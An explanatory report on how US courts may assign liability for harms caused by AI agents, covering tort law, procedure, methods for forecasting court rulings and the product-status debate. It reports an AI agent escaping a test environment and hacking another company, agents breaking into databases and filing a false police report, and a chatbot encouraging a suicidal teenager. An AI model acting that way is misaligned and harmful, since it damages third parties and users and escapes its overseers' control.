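# Forecasting how courts will assign liability for harms caused by autonomous AI

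## The parts of a liability lawsuit and what there is to forecast

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or buying things, without a person approving each step. When an agent harms someone, the victim can ask a court to make someone pay, usually the developer (the company that built the AI model), the deployer (the business that put it to work) or the user (the person who gave it the task). Judges in the United States will mostly decide these cases with older law made for cars, software, employees and websites. Forecasting their decisions means predicting which of those older rules they will apply, and what results the rules will produce on facts that nobody had in mind when courts first framed them.

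In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general sued in November, calling the company a public nuisance and asking a judge to order changes to its practices and take away the profits from the risky ones (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the state's suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

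The word "agent" can be misleading here. In law, it has long meant a person who acts on another's behalf and whose acts can become the other's responsibility. AI agents are agents in the engineering sense, and whether courts will also treat them as legal agents is an open question.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order compensation. The most familiar tort is negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, gives the example of a driver who causes a fatal crash while looking at a phone.

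To win, the plaintiff (the party who sues) must show that the motorist owed a duty of care and breached it, here by glancing at the phone. Drivers owe reasonable care to pedestrians and other drivers, while doctors owe their patients the stricter standard of the medical profession. The breach must be a factual cause of the harm, meaning that the death would not have happened without the glance. It must also be a proximate cause, meaning that its connection to the harm is close enough for the law to impose liability; typically a defendant is liable only for injuries that it could reasonably have anticipated. Finally, the plaintiff must have suffered damage of a kind that the law recognises.

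*The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, a teaching outline from Lewis & Clark Law School, separates the two causal elements, which are easily confused. Under its test for factual causation, the question is whether the plaintiff would still have suffered the harm if the defendant had done what a reasonable person would have done. This is usually easy to answer for a driver, but for an AI agent it may depend on whether one more round of testing would have changed what the system did on a particular occasion. That is harder to establish because the same system may not behave the same way twice.

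Strict liability can apply even if the defendant was careful. Its main example is products liability, under which a person injured by a defective product can recover damages from the seller. One rationale is that a business can usually bear or insure against the loss better than the customer can. The plaintiff must still prove that the defendant sold the product and was in the business of selling such products, that the product was already defective when sold, and that the defect actually caused the injury and was closely enough connected to it. A developer that fails to convince a court that its AI model isn't a product can therefore still win by arguing that the model wasn't defective.

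Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong because of one's relationship to them. An employer is liable for torts that employees commit while doing the company's business, but ordinarily not for those outside the scope of the job. When an AI agent causes harm, the deployer will point out that the agent is not an employee, and the plaintiff will answer that it was doing an employee's work.

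### From complaint to judgment

A civil case starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what happened, why the defendant is responsible and what the court should do about it. Under federal rules the defendant generally has 21 days to answer. Before answering, it can move to dismiss the case. The U.S. Courts guide for journalists lists the usual grounds: the court has no authority over the dispute, the papers were not delivered properly, the plaintiff has suffered no harm of its own, or the complaint does not state a claim that the law recognises.

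That last ground is the most important one to follow in AI cases. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy. If the complaint alleges that a developer knew its agent broke into outside systems and released it anyway, the judge accepts that as true when ruling on the motion. So when a news report says that a suit against an AI company "can go forward", no court has yet found that the company did anything wrong. The ruling may still matter a great deal. It may be the first in which a judge says that an AI model can count as a product, and it clears the way for discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

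After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, which the judge decides on evidence rather than allegations. The judge grants the request if no factual dispute needs a trial and the law clearly favours one side. Otherwise the case goes to trial, often before a jury of six to twelve people. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, the jury decides whether the defendant is responsible for the harm and then how much it must pay. The plaintiff has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true, which is much easier than meeting the "reasonable doubt" standard of criminal law.

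Juries normally decide both causal elements as well, unless the evidence leaves no room for reasonable dispute. This makes forecasting harder, because whether a harm was foreseeable may be the most important question about AI agents, yet juries generally give no reasons and the next jury is free to disagree. The loser can appeal, but appeal judges mostly review legal rulings rather than findings of fact. A defendant that loses a motion to dismiss must usually wait until the case is over to appeal.

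Very few cases reach trial. Federal district courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and 1,681 of them (0.4%) reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*. In 1990 the share was 4.3%, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. The 2025 share was somewhat higher in the miscellaneous category of "other torts" between residents of different states, where 58 of 3,311 cases (1.8%) reached trial. Cases that don't reach trial end with a judge's order, a settlement or the plaintiff giving up. A settlement sets no precedent, and its terms often stay private, so outsiders learn little from it.

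### Whose rulings count

Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, and judges made much of it case by case. Courts in different states can therefore give different answers to the same question about the same AI agent.

*Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025), a handout from Georgetown's law school, explains that a court must follow the higher courts that cover its territory, while the weight it gives other rulings depends on their reasoning. The federal system has 94 district courts, where trials take place, 12 regional courts of appeals above them, and the Supreme Court at the top. A district court's decision does not bind any other court, so if a federal trial judge in California rules that an AI agent is a product, other judges do not have to follow that ruling, even in the same courthouse. A court of appeals binds the district courts beneath it but not the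 other eleven regional courts of appeals. Each state has its own court system, usually with its own supreme court, and federal district and appeals courts do not bind state courts.

Federal courts can hear state tort claims between residents of different states when more than $75,000 is at stake. Since the Supreme Court's 1938 decision in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins*, they have had to apply state law in such cases as the state's highest court would. If that court has never ruled on the point, the federal judge has to predict how it would rule, which lawyers call making an Erie guess. Gregg Costa, a federal appeals judge, acknowledged in a 2019 opinion that federal courts sometimes get these guesses wrong.

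A federal judge's prediction about state law can introduce a new kind of claim in that state. *An Erie Silence* (Shaull, 2020) describes a couple who crashed into an overturned truck in Minnesota and sued the haulage company for, among other things, negligently selecting its driver. Minnesota's courts had never said whether such a claim existed. In 2018 a federal judge predicted that they would recognise it, and the couple survived summary judgment on that issue, although they had not yet proved that anyone was careless.

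Shaull checked a random sample of 100 such predictions from the federal courts of the Eighth Circuit, which covers seven states from Arkansas to North Dakota. State courts had endorsed 23, and five had been rejected, one of them by a legislature. The state's highest court had never cited the other 72. Shaull considers this a fairly good record, which seems generous, because the lack of citation may mean either that the court agreed or that the question never came up again. The count better supports the more modest claim that a federal prediction, right or wrong, can remain the only answer for many years, since at least 39 of the 72 were fifteen or more years old.

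A federal court's wrong guess about state law can also leave one state with two rules. A federal appeals court refused to enforce Tennessee's cap on punitive damages after the state's supreme court had kept the question for seven months and then declined to answer it. Nearly five years later, Tennessee's own courts were still reducing awards to the cap, and the state's supreme court had indicated that it would have disagreed with the federal judges. Asking the state court first, called certification, does not always work even where it is available. Shaull notes that seven of the ten largest states, including California, Texas and New York, do not accept certified questions from federal trial courts.

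### Law as prediction

Lawyers predict court rulings for their clients every day, and a judge making an Erie guess does the same. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes defined law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact" and nothing more. He asked his readers to look at law as a "bad man" would, someone who cares nothing for ethics but wants to avoid paying damages or going to prison. To such a person, a legal duty is just a prediction that a court will make him suffer if he does, or fails to do, a certain thing.

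Holmes also observed that a lawyer describing a contract leaves out that the client wore a white hat when making it, because the lawyer foresees that the court will act the same way whatever the client wore. Much of the dispute over AI agents is about whether their autonomy is irrelevant in the same way. The fact that no human chose the act doesn't matter if courts would treat the damage just as they treat damage from a badly written script, but otherwise it may decide the case.

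Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general tort and contract principles, developed case by case, can govern AI as they governed earlier technologies. He is arguing against premature legislation, so his claim is about who should make the law and is not a forecast. But if judges share his view, the old rules will carry over with few changes and a forecaster can rely on them. Holmes gives a reason for caution. "You can give any conclusion a logical form," he wrote, and behind the form lies a judgment about policy, often an unconscious one. Courts can easily apply "reasonable care" to AI agents, but they can use it to justify a verdict for either side, so a forecaster cannot deduce the outcome from the rule alone.

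There are three separate things to forecast. The first is who wins a given case. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, collected 102,721 civil cases from federal and state courts in 12 states. Plaintiffs lost 44% of them and won 22%, and 34% settled. A statistical model given only the record before the outcome predicted the right one of these three results for 61% of filings, compared with 45% for always guessing "settlement". Tort cases were the most predictable, and cases with corporate parties were among the least. A company's suit over an AI agent is likely to fall into both groups. The model's most useful information was how similar earlier cases had ended, and there are hardly any such cases for AI agents.

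Forecasters can also predict which rule courts will adopt. The rule matters to far more people than the result of one case, and it can favor the side that lost. A victim may lose for lack of proof in a decision that exposes every developer in the state to later suits, and a developer with a weak appeal may settle to prevent such a decision. Shaull's 23 endorsements and 5 rejections are a rough track record for this kind of forecast, though the forecasters were judges.

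Forecasters can also predict how much the defendant will pay. Compensatory damages are meant to cover the victim's loss, so $3,000 of property damage should lead to an award of about $3,000. Courts can add damages for pain and suffering, and punitive damages for especially bad conduct, though statutes may cap either. A defendant may owe only a share of the total, or settle for less.

### The cloud-agent hypothetical

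Suppose a business deploys an AI agent to manage its cloud account, the rented computers and storage the business runs on. An employee tells the agent to cut costs. While doing this, the agent enters another company's system, which nobody told it to do, and destroys data worth $10 million. Nobody is hurt. The victim has no contract with the business or the agent's developer, and the three companies are from different states. The victim sues both the business and the developer.

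The first half of this story resembles real allegations. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups brought against five AI developers, alleges that agents acting without human control got into an Australian government healthcare database and tried to hack a university's digital library. But the groups want an injunction, a court order to change conduct, and California wants orders and profits. Neither suit addresses what a developer owes to a company whose data its agent destroyed.

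A court hearing this hypothetical case would face roughly the following questions. A judge can often answer the early ones on a motion to dismiss, while the later ones need evidence and mostly go to a jury. The victim must win on every question that a legal theory raises, so a defendant can defeat that theory by winning on any one of them.

1. May this court decide the case, and which state's law applies?
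2. Does some other law shield the defendant? A developer might invoke free speech, or Section 230, the federal statute that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of content supplied by others.
3. Is the agent a product, and if so, was it defective?
4. Did the developer or the business owe a duty of care to a stranger, for this kind of loss? Much depends on whether lost data is damaged property or purely financial harm, which tort law generally does not compensate.
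5. Did either of them fail to take reasonable care, for instance in testing the agent or in limiting what it could reach? Failing that, must the business answer for the agent as it would for an employee?
6. Would the data have survived if they had taken that care, or if the product had been free of the defect?
7. Was this kind of harm foreseeable, or did some later event break the legal link between the defendant's conduct and the loss?
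8. How should the bill fall among the developer, the business, the employee and the victim, whose own security may have been poor?
9. What was the data worth, and does anyone owe punitive damages on top?

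## Methods for predicting court decisions and their record

Researchers have tested forecasts of court decisions mostly on the US Supreme Court, which is a convenient place to try out a method. The same nine justices decide about sixty cases a year and publish their votes, and almost every case ends with the Court affirming or reversing a lower court's decision. Few lawsuits over AI agents will reach the Court, however, because tort law is mostly state law.

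Any method has to beat a baseline, meaning a simple rule that requires no knowledge of the case. For the Supreme Court, the usual baseline is to guess "reverse" every time, because the Court chooses its own cases and mostly takes those where the justices suspect a mistake. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) found that the Court reversed in 63% of cases over the 35 terms up to 2015. A method that was right 70% of the time over the same terms would therefore beat the baseline by only seven percentage points.

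### Experts, algorithms and crowds

Before the Supreme Court's 2002 term, which began that October, Theodore Ruger and three colleagues built a statistical model to test against legal experts in predicting the Court's decisions. The model used classification trees, which are series of simple questions where each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. It needed only six facts about a case: which court it came from, its area of law, what kind of party was on each side, whether the lower court's decision leaned left or right, and whether the party appealing had raised a constitutional claim.

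The experts were 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers. They forecast only cases in their own fields, before oral argument, when they had roughly the same information as the model. According to *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz 2026), the model predicted 75% of cases correctly and the experts 59%. Taking the experts' majority vote on each case raised their accuracy to 66%. The model and the experts were almost equally accurate on the votes of individual justices, at 67% to 68%, so more of the experts' mistakes seem to have been on the votes that decided cases.

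The contest covered a single term, and the trees worked only for the justices who had sat together since 1994. Katz and colleagues wanted a method that would still work when the justices changed. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees, each grown from a different random part of the data. Their inputs came from a hand-coded database of Supreme Court cases. They included the issue, the parties, the court below, how often each justice had voted to reverse in the past, and how far the justice's politics were from those of the lower court's decision. For each term between 1816 and 2015, they trained the forest only on earlier terms and then used it to predict every vote. They took the majority of the predicted votes as the predicted outcome of the case.

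Over about 28,000 cases, the forest correctly predicted 70.2% of outcomes and 71.9% of votes. Always guessing "reverse" would have done badly over two centuries, because for most of that time the Court usually affirmed. Katz and colleagues therefore also compared the forest with a rule that guesses whichever result was more common in the previous ten terms. That rule got 67.5% of cases right, with a slightly unfair advantage, since the researchers chose ten terms knowing in hindsight that this length worked best. Still, with about 1,500 columns of data, the forest beat the rule by less than three percentage points. In the years after John Roberts became Chief Justice, it did worse against the simple rules than it had for over a century.

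People's forecasts were more accurate when many were combined. In 2009 Josh Blackman launched FantasySCOTUS, an online league in which anyone could predict the justices' votes. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*, studied more than 600,000 predictions by over 7,000 players. They developed ways to combine these predictions into a single forecast and, in simulations on past terms, got 80.8% of cases right. Unlike Ruger's experts, the players could follow the oral argument, read the commentary and wait until just before the decision.

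The crowd's accuracy varies a good deal from year to year. It fell from 83% of cases in the 2023 term to 76% in the 2024 term, according to *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Blackman wrote on the same blog in 2026 that interest in the league has faded, partly because recent appointments have left fewer votes in doubt.

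In a prediction market, a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 40 cents implies a probability of about 40%. In one of the largest legal markets so far, traders bet more than $10 million on whether the Supreme Court would uphold President Trump's worldwide tariffs. The implied probability that it would was about 40% on the morning of the oral argument in November 2025 and about 25% afterwards. The government lost in February 2026. However, a market needs a question with a clear yes or no answer, and a ruling may not provide one. A court could hold that AI agents are products but that the one in the case wasn't defective, or send the case back on a procedural point.

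In forecasting tournaments, participants give probabilities without placing bets. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*, organised with *The Economist*, invited people to compete with language models on cases from the 2025 term. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI systems have probably caught up on general questions with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in such tournaments. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so its comparison relies on extrapolation.

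### Scoring a probability

The tariff market put the government's chance of winning at 25%, and the government lost. A forecast of 10% or 45% would also have favored a loss, so this one result does not show that 25% was accurate. Judging the market's probabilities requires comparing many forecasts with their outcomes.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. A forecaster who gives each of 100 rulings a 70% chance is well calibrated at that level if about 70 of them happen. According to research that Lera and colleagues cite, lawyers are often poorly calibrated when they assess their own cases. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster may be unable to tell one case from another. For example, someone who knew only that the Supreme Court would reverse in 73% of cases could achieve perfect calibration by giving every case a 73% chance of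 reversal.

The Brier score rewards both skills. For each forecast, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives three lawsuits against AI developers an 80%, a 60% and a 30% chance of surviving a motion to dismiss. The first two survive and the third doesn't:

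- (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16
- (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

The average is about 0.10. Answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25. If the forecaster had given the third suit a 95% chance, that one mistake would have raised the average to 0.37, which is worse than always answering "50%".

### Language models and the Supreme Court

Stiglitz assembled about a thousand Supreme Court decisions from the 2010 term onwards, with the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument transcript for each. Language models condensed each case's material into a structured summary, which covered what was at stake in choosing one legal rule over another and how each justice had questioned the two sides. Stiglitz then trained a version of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, to estimate from the summary the probability that each justice would vote to reverse. Simulating each case many times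 with those probabilities gave a probability for the outcome. Stiglitz tested the method on the 2024 term, which was not in the training data.

Stiglitz also reran the older methods on the same term, so they can all go in one table.

| Method, on the 2024 term | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's language model | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% |
| Random forest of Katz and colleagues | 68% | 75% |
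| The same forest, using only what was known at oral argument | 68% | 73% |
| Ruger's method, adapted to the new justices | 68% | 72% |
| Always guessing "reverse" | 65% | 73% |

The older algorithms predict case outcomes no better or only barely better than the baseline. The random forest's small lead disappears when it forecasts at the time of argument, before it can use how long the Court has been taking to decide the case. That input is informative because the quickest decisions are nearly all unanimous.

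The new model's lead is also small. It got 46 of 56 cases right, while always guessing "reverse" would have got 41. The crowd got 42 of the 55 it forecast. A gap of four or five cases in a single term could easily be luck, and Stiglitz urges caution for this reason. The crowd was still clearly better at predicting individual votes, though it could wait longer before settling on a forecast.

Most of the model's errors were predictions of reversal in cases where the Court affirmed. It correctly predicted only 7 of the 15 affirmances, and only 1 of the 6 unanimous ones. In the 16 cases about economic activity, probably the category closest to a suit against an AI company, the published figures imply that the model predicted reversal every time and was right in 12. The baseline would also have been right in 12.

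The model's probabilities were reasonably good, with Brier scores of 0.17 for votes and 0.16 for cases. A forecaster who gave every vote a 65% chance of reversal would have done worse, scoring about 0.23, as would one who gave every case a 73% chance, scoring about 0.20. Stiglitz reports a larger advantage for votes by comparing the model with a forecaster who is certain of reversal every time, but that forecaster's score of 0.35 is easy to beat.

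Most lawyers will ask a general-purpose model rather than train their own. Stiglitz mentions a study by Amit Haim and colleagues in which such models got between 76% and 82% of cases right in the 2023 term, a little below the crowd. But in *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the 2025 term and concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the models' accuracy on individual justices' votes came from the ordinary split between conservatives and liberals and owed little to analysis of the case. The models also predicted too many divided decisions, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved on narrow technical grounds.

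Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* describes a rougher test on the 2024 term that found the same tendency. Given the briefs, a popular AI model predicted that 21% of decisions would be unanimous and 42% would split 6–3. In fact, 42% were unanimous. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may not show this tendency.

A model's share of correct votes can overstate how well it predicts cases. Consider a model that always predicts a 6–3 reversal, with six conservatives outvoting three liberals. If the Court reverses unanimously, the model gets six of the nine votes and the winner right, even though the justices did not split by ideology. In a 5–4 decision, a model can get eight of the nine votes right and still pick the wrong winner. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued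 Case Outcomes?*, draws the same distinction between predicting votes and predicting winners.

Feldman also gives an example of people misreading an oral argument. After the argument in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to let police use geofence warrants, which demand location records for phones near a crime. The Court later ruled 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's records was a search, which made it subject to constitutional limits that the government had hoped to avoid.

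### Forecasting ordinary lawsuits

The Supreme Court nearly always gives an answer, but ordinary lawsuits often settle, so a method for forecasting them has to count settlement as an outcome. The model that Lera and colleagues built does this, and its 61% accuracy beat the 45% for always guessing "settlement". (That baseline is higher than the overall settlement rate because settlements were more common among the later filings that the researchers used for testing.)

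The cases began between 1996 and 2022 and contain 835,190 filings and court orders. A language model answered a fixed set of questions about each document, such as the area of law, the evidence and the status of any pending motion. The researchers also converted each text into a list of numbers, so that documents with similar facts or arguments got similar numbers. They used these to find the 10, 50 and 1,000 earlier cases most like the current one and check how often the plaintiffs had won. They added the track records of the judge and the law firms, and combined everything with gradient-boosted decision trees, which are added one at a time, each reducing the errors left by the earlier ones. The combined model trained on the earliest 80% of cases and then forecast the rest, updating its forecast at every new filing.

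Predictions based on basic facts such as the area of law, the kinds of party and the stage of the case were 58% accurate. Adding all the other information, including details about judges and law firms, raised accuracy to only 61%.

The model's accuracy varied widely with its confidence. When it gave a plaintiff win a probability above 90%, it was right 97% of the time, and for plaintiff losses it was right 95% of the time. Such forecasts are reliable enough for a litigant to take seriously, but the model made them for only about one document in twenty. When its probabilities fell in the middle of the range, it was right about half the time. It also correctly labelled only 40% of the documents from cases that plaintiffs went on to win.

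To compare cases, Lera and colleagues needed a single number for how uncertain each forecast was. They used entropy. Take each of the three probabilities, multiply it by its natural logarithm, add up the results and change the sign:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃)

The entropy is 0 when the model gives one outcome a probability of 100%, and about 1.10, its maximum, when it gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third. A forecast of 70% for a settlement, 20% for a loss and 10% for a win has an entropy of 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. The average forecast in the study was slightly more uncertain than that.

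By this measure, tort cases were the most predictable and cases with corporate parties were among the least. Of the seven areas of law, disputes over property, intellectual property and business had the highest entropy. State courts were easier to forecast than federal ones, probably because they handle so many routine claims. A tort case in which one company sues another in federal court, as in the hypothetical about the deleted cloud data, is therefore harder to predict than one in which an injured person sues a company in state court. Adding up the study's coefficients gives a difference in uncertainty of about half a standard deviation, other things being equal. So even though torts are predictable on average, a particular tort case involving an AI agent may not be.

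A forecaster also cannot expect a case to become more predictable as it goes on. Forecasts for later filings were more uncertain than those for early ones, because easy cases end sooner and drop out. Among cases of the same final length, the uncertainty stayed about the same throughout. The public record of a hard case did not, on average, make it easier to predict, though the two sides may well learn a lot from each other's documents and from private negotiations.

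Settlement was most common at intermediate uncertainty. About a quarter of the documents with the most predictable outcomes came from cases that settled. The share rose to more than half at low to intermediate entropy and fell to about a third among the most uncertain. One explanation is that nobody negotiates over a hopeless case, while in a very uncertain one the two sides disagree too much about their chances. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, however, because a forecast with the highest possible entropy gives each of the three outcomes, including settlement, a probability of one third.

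A weakness in the outcome labels affects all these numbers. A case that settles privately may appear in the court record only as a dismissal, which Lera and colleagues count as a loss for the plaintiff, so some of the model's confident forecasts of a loss may concern plaintiffs who received money.

### When the answer is in the data

A forecasting study can suffer from leakage, which means that the model is given information that did not exist before the decision. Leakage is common because courts publish their judgments but often not the papers that the parties filed beforehand. Many studies therefore take the facts of a case from the judgment itself, which the judge wrote after deciding the case. A model can then guess who lost from a phrase such as "the claimant failed to show", without any legal insight.

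Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured the effect in 33,158 claims before UK employment tribunals, which hear disputes such as unfair dismissal. Their models predicted a win, a loss or some other result from a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts. Language models had extracted both from the judgment. The researchers scored the predictions with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 here. It is the average of three scores, one for each result, that combine how often the model is right when it predicts that result with the share of actual instances it finds.

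The best model based on three-word phrases scored 62.27, while doctoral students in employment law scored about 51 from the same summaries. The researchers then used a language model to find phrases that gave away the result, and it flagged 200 of the 5,000 in use. A model given only those 200 phrases had almost no information about what had happened in each case, but it still scored 56.07, higher than the students.

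The opposite experiment was more reassuring. When the researchers deleted the 200 phrases and retrained the model, it scored 61.62, hardly less than before. Watson and colleagues conclude that published judgments are usable if researchers check them for leakage. That may be too generous. The list of phrases was unreliable, since the language model's labels agreed with a law professor's only 53% of the time on a sample. The list included "unauthorised deduction from", which begins the name of a common claim about unpaid wages and doesn't reveal the outcome by itself. It presumably also missed phrases that did reveal the outcome. Deleting phrases also can't fix the deeper problem that the summaries describe the facts as the tribunal found them, when nobody knows before the hearing whose version of events the tribunal will believe.

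Studies that use real filings avoid this. Watson and colleagues discuss research on the European Court of Human Rights in which accuracy fell when the models had to work from documents written before the judgment. Lera and colleagues excluded the filing that recorded the outcome and all later ones, and compared each case only with cases that had ended before it began. Their 61% is therefore more believable than many higher figures.

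Language models bring another form of leakage. A model's training data may include reports of the decision, in which case the model can reproduce the result instead of predicting it. This risk is particularly high when testing a current model on older AI lawsuits, which the press covered heavily. The safest test is to record the forecast before the court rules.

### What carries over to lawsuits over AI agents

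All these methods are limited by the shortage of earlier cases about AI agents. The newest cases in Lera and colleagues' sample date from 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. For the complaint about the deleted cloud data, their model would have to rely on looser matches, perhaps suits over hacking, faulty software or careless contractors. Plaintiffs may have fared quite differently in each of these groups. Deciding which group the case belongs with is a large part of the court's job, so the model's prediction would depend on an assumed answer to the question a forecaster most wants to ask.

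The methods also predict who will win, not which rule the court will adopt. None of the models described here can output a prediction such as "the court will treat AI models as products". In Feldman's example from the 2025 term, reporters correctly expected after the argument in *Louisiana v. Callais* that the Supreme Court would weaken the Voting Rights Act, but the ruling's scope and legal basis were much harder to foresee.

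Supreme Court forecasters also know who will decide a case, and they have years of votes, opinions and questions from each justice. According to an article in the National Law Review, there is often much less of this information about lower-court judges, and unsettled law is harder to predict in any case. A plaintiff who has just filed a suit against an AI company may not know which judge will hear it, and nobody has a record of how the jurors have voted before.

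One way around the lack of data may be to have a language model play the judge. Posner and Saran (2026) tried this in *Judge AI*, repeating with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The defendant was either remorseful or unrepentant, which should have made no legal difference, and the precedent either supported or opposed a conviction. The judges tended to favour the remorseful defendant and gave the precedent less weight than the law required. GPT-4o followed the precedent and disregarded whether the defendant was remorseful, much as law students had done, and tests on other models mostly gave the same result. A simulated judge could help a forecaster see which outcome precedent supports, but it would probably underestimate how much a badly hurt plaintiff or an unpopular AI company affects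 the people deciding the case.

Statistics on past cases are still a useful starting point. In the study by Lera and colleagues, extra detail about the facts, the judge and the lawyers helped most in cases that were already fairly clear. In the most uncertain group, when the two models disagreed, the one that used only basic facts did slightly better than the one with the extra detail. For a new kind of AI case, it therefore seems sensible to start with the base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurred in a broad set of comparable cases, and to move far from it only with good reason.

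It will take some time to learn whether such forecasts are reliable. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of ten unrelated rulings on AI liability. There is about a 92% chance that between five and nine of them will match the prediction. But if the true chance of each ruling were 50% or 90%, the count would still fall in that range more than 60% of the time. Ten rulings are therefore too few to distinguish a calibrated forecaster from one who is off by 20 percentage points. Actual rulings on AI liability will also influence one another, because judges read each other's opinions, so even more of them will be needed.

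## Whether AI counts as a product and when it is defective

Strict liability covers products, so a plaintiff who may struggle to prove carelessness has good reason to argue that an AI system is a product. Trial judges have started to accept this argument for some apps. The plaintiff must also prove that the system was defective, and there is still hardly any case law on what would make an AI system defective.

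### Software as a service or as information

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements, and US courts often take their definitions from them. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count if their distribution and use are similar enough. Services do not count, even when a business sells them.

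Software fits this definition badly. Much early business software was custom-made, so buying it was more like hiring an engineer than buying a machine. Customers usually got a licence instead of ownership, and the contract limited what they could recover if the program failed. Most failures also caused only lost time or money, and tort law seldom compensates purely financial loss. Notes to the Restatement suggest borrowing a distinction from sales law, which treats mass-market software as a good and custom software as a service. An AI agent has features of both, because the developer offers the same model to everyone but runs it on its own servers, where it does a different job for each customer.

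The other obstacle is a line of cases about books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which wild mushrooms to eat, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable. It reasoned that a physical book is a product but the ideas in it are not, and it worried that authors would keep useful ideas to themselves if they had to pay for every innocent mistake.

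The same court had earlier approved strict liability for the maker of an inaccurate aviation chart. It explained the difference by comparing the chart to a compass and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. It also remarked that software that fails to do what its makers designed it to do might be a product. That remark was not binding because the decision did not depend on it.

Later courts mostly applied the rule about books to newer media. They refused to impose strict liability for a video game and for films and websites that bereaved families blamed for killings. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to an algorithm. A New Jersey court had used a risk score in deciding to release a man who allegedly committed murder days later, and the victim's mother sued the foundation behind the scoring system. The appeals court held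 that the system wasn't a product, partly because it supplied information and recommendations to judges.

An agent that deletes a company's data is more like the compass than the book, because nobody has to read its output, believe it and act on it before the harm happens. But agents also cause harm through what they write. The suit by Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups alleges that an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. If someone sued over the consequences of such a report, the developer could argue that the harm came from the content of a message, and the plaintiff could reply that the agent should not have sent it.

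### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling on whether an AI chatbot can be a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Judge Anne Conway was deciding a motion to dismiss, so she took the plaintiff's account of the facts as true.

According to that account, Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app, which was then listed as suitable for children aged 12 and over, lets users talk to chatbots that play characters. The characters stutter and say "uhm", appear to type their replies, and often insist that they are real people. Sewell mostly talked to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. Some conversations were sexual, and he wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. He withdrew to his room and quit the basketball team. A therapist,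 who did not know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, told the character that he could come home to her right away, and received an encouraging reply. He killed himself moments later.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had developed an earlier chatbot model at Google, which refused to release it publicly in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. In 2024 Google rehired them as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license Character's technology. Garcia's claims included strict products liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment. Character answered that its app was a service and that the First Amendment barred all the claims. Google added that it had not made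 or distributed the app.

The Florida Supreme Court had never decided whether an app like this is a product. It had adopted an older Restatement rule that gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define the term. In new situations, the court considers whether strict liability would serve its purpose and what other states have done. It had already extended the rule to protect bystanders and to cover companies that lease out products.

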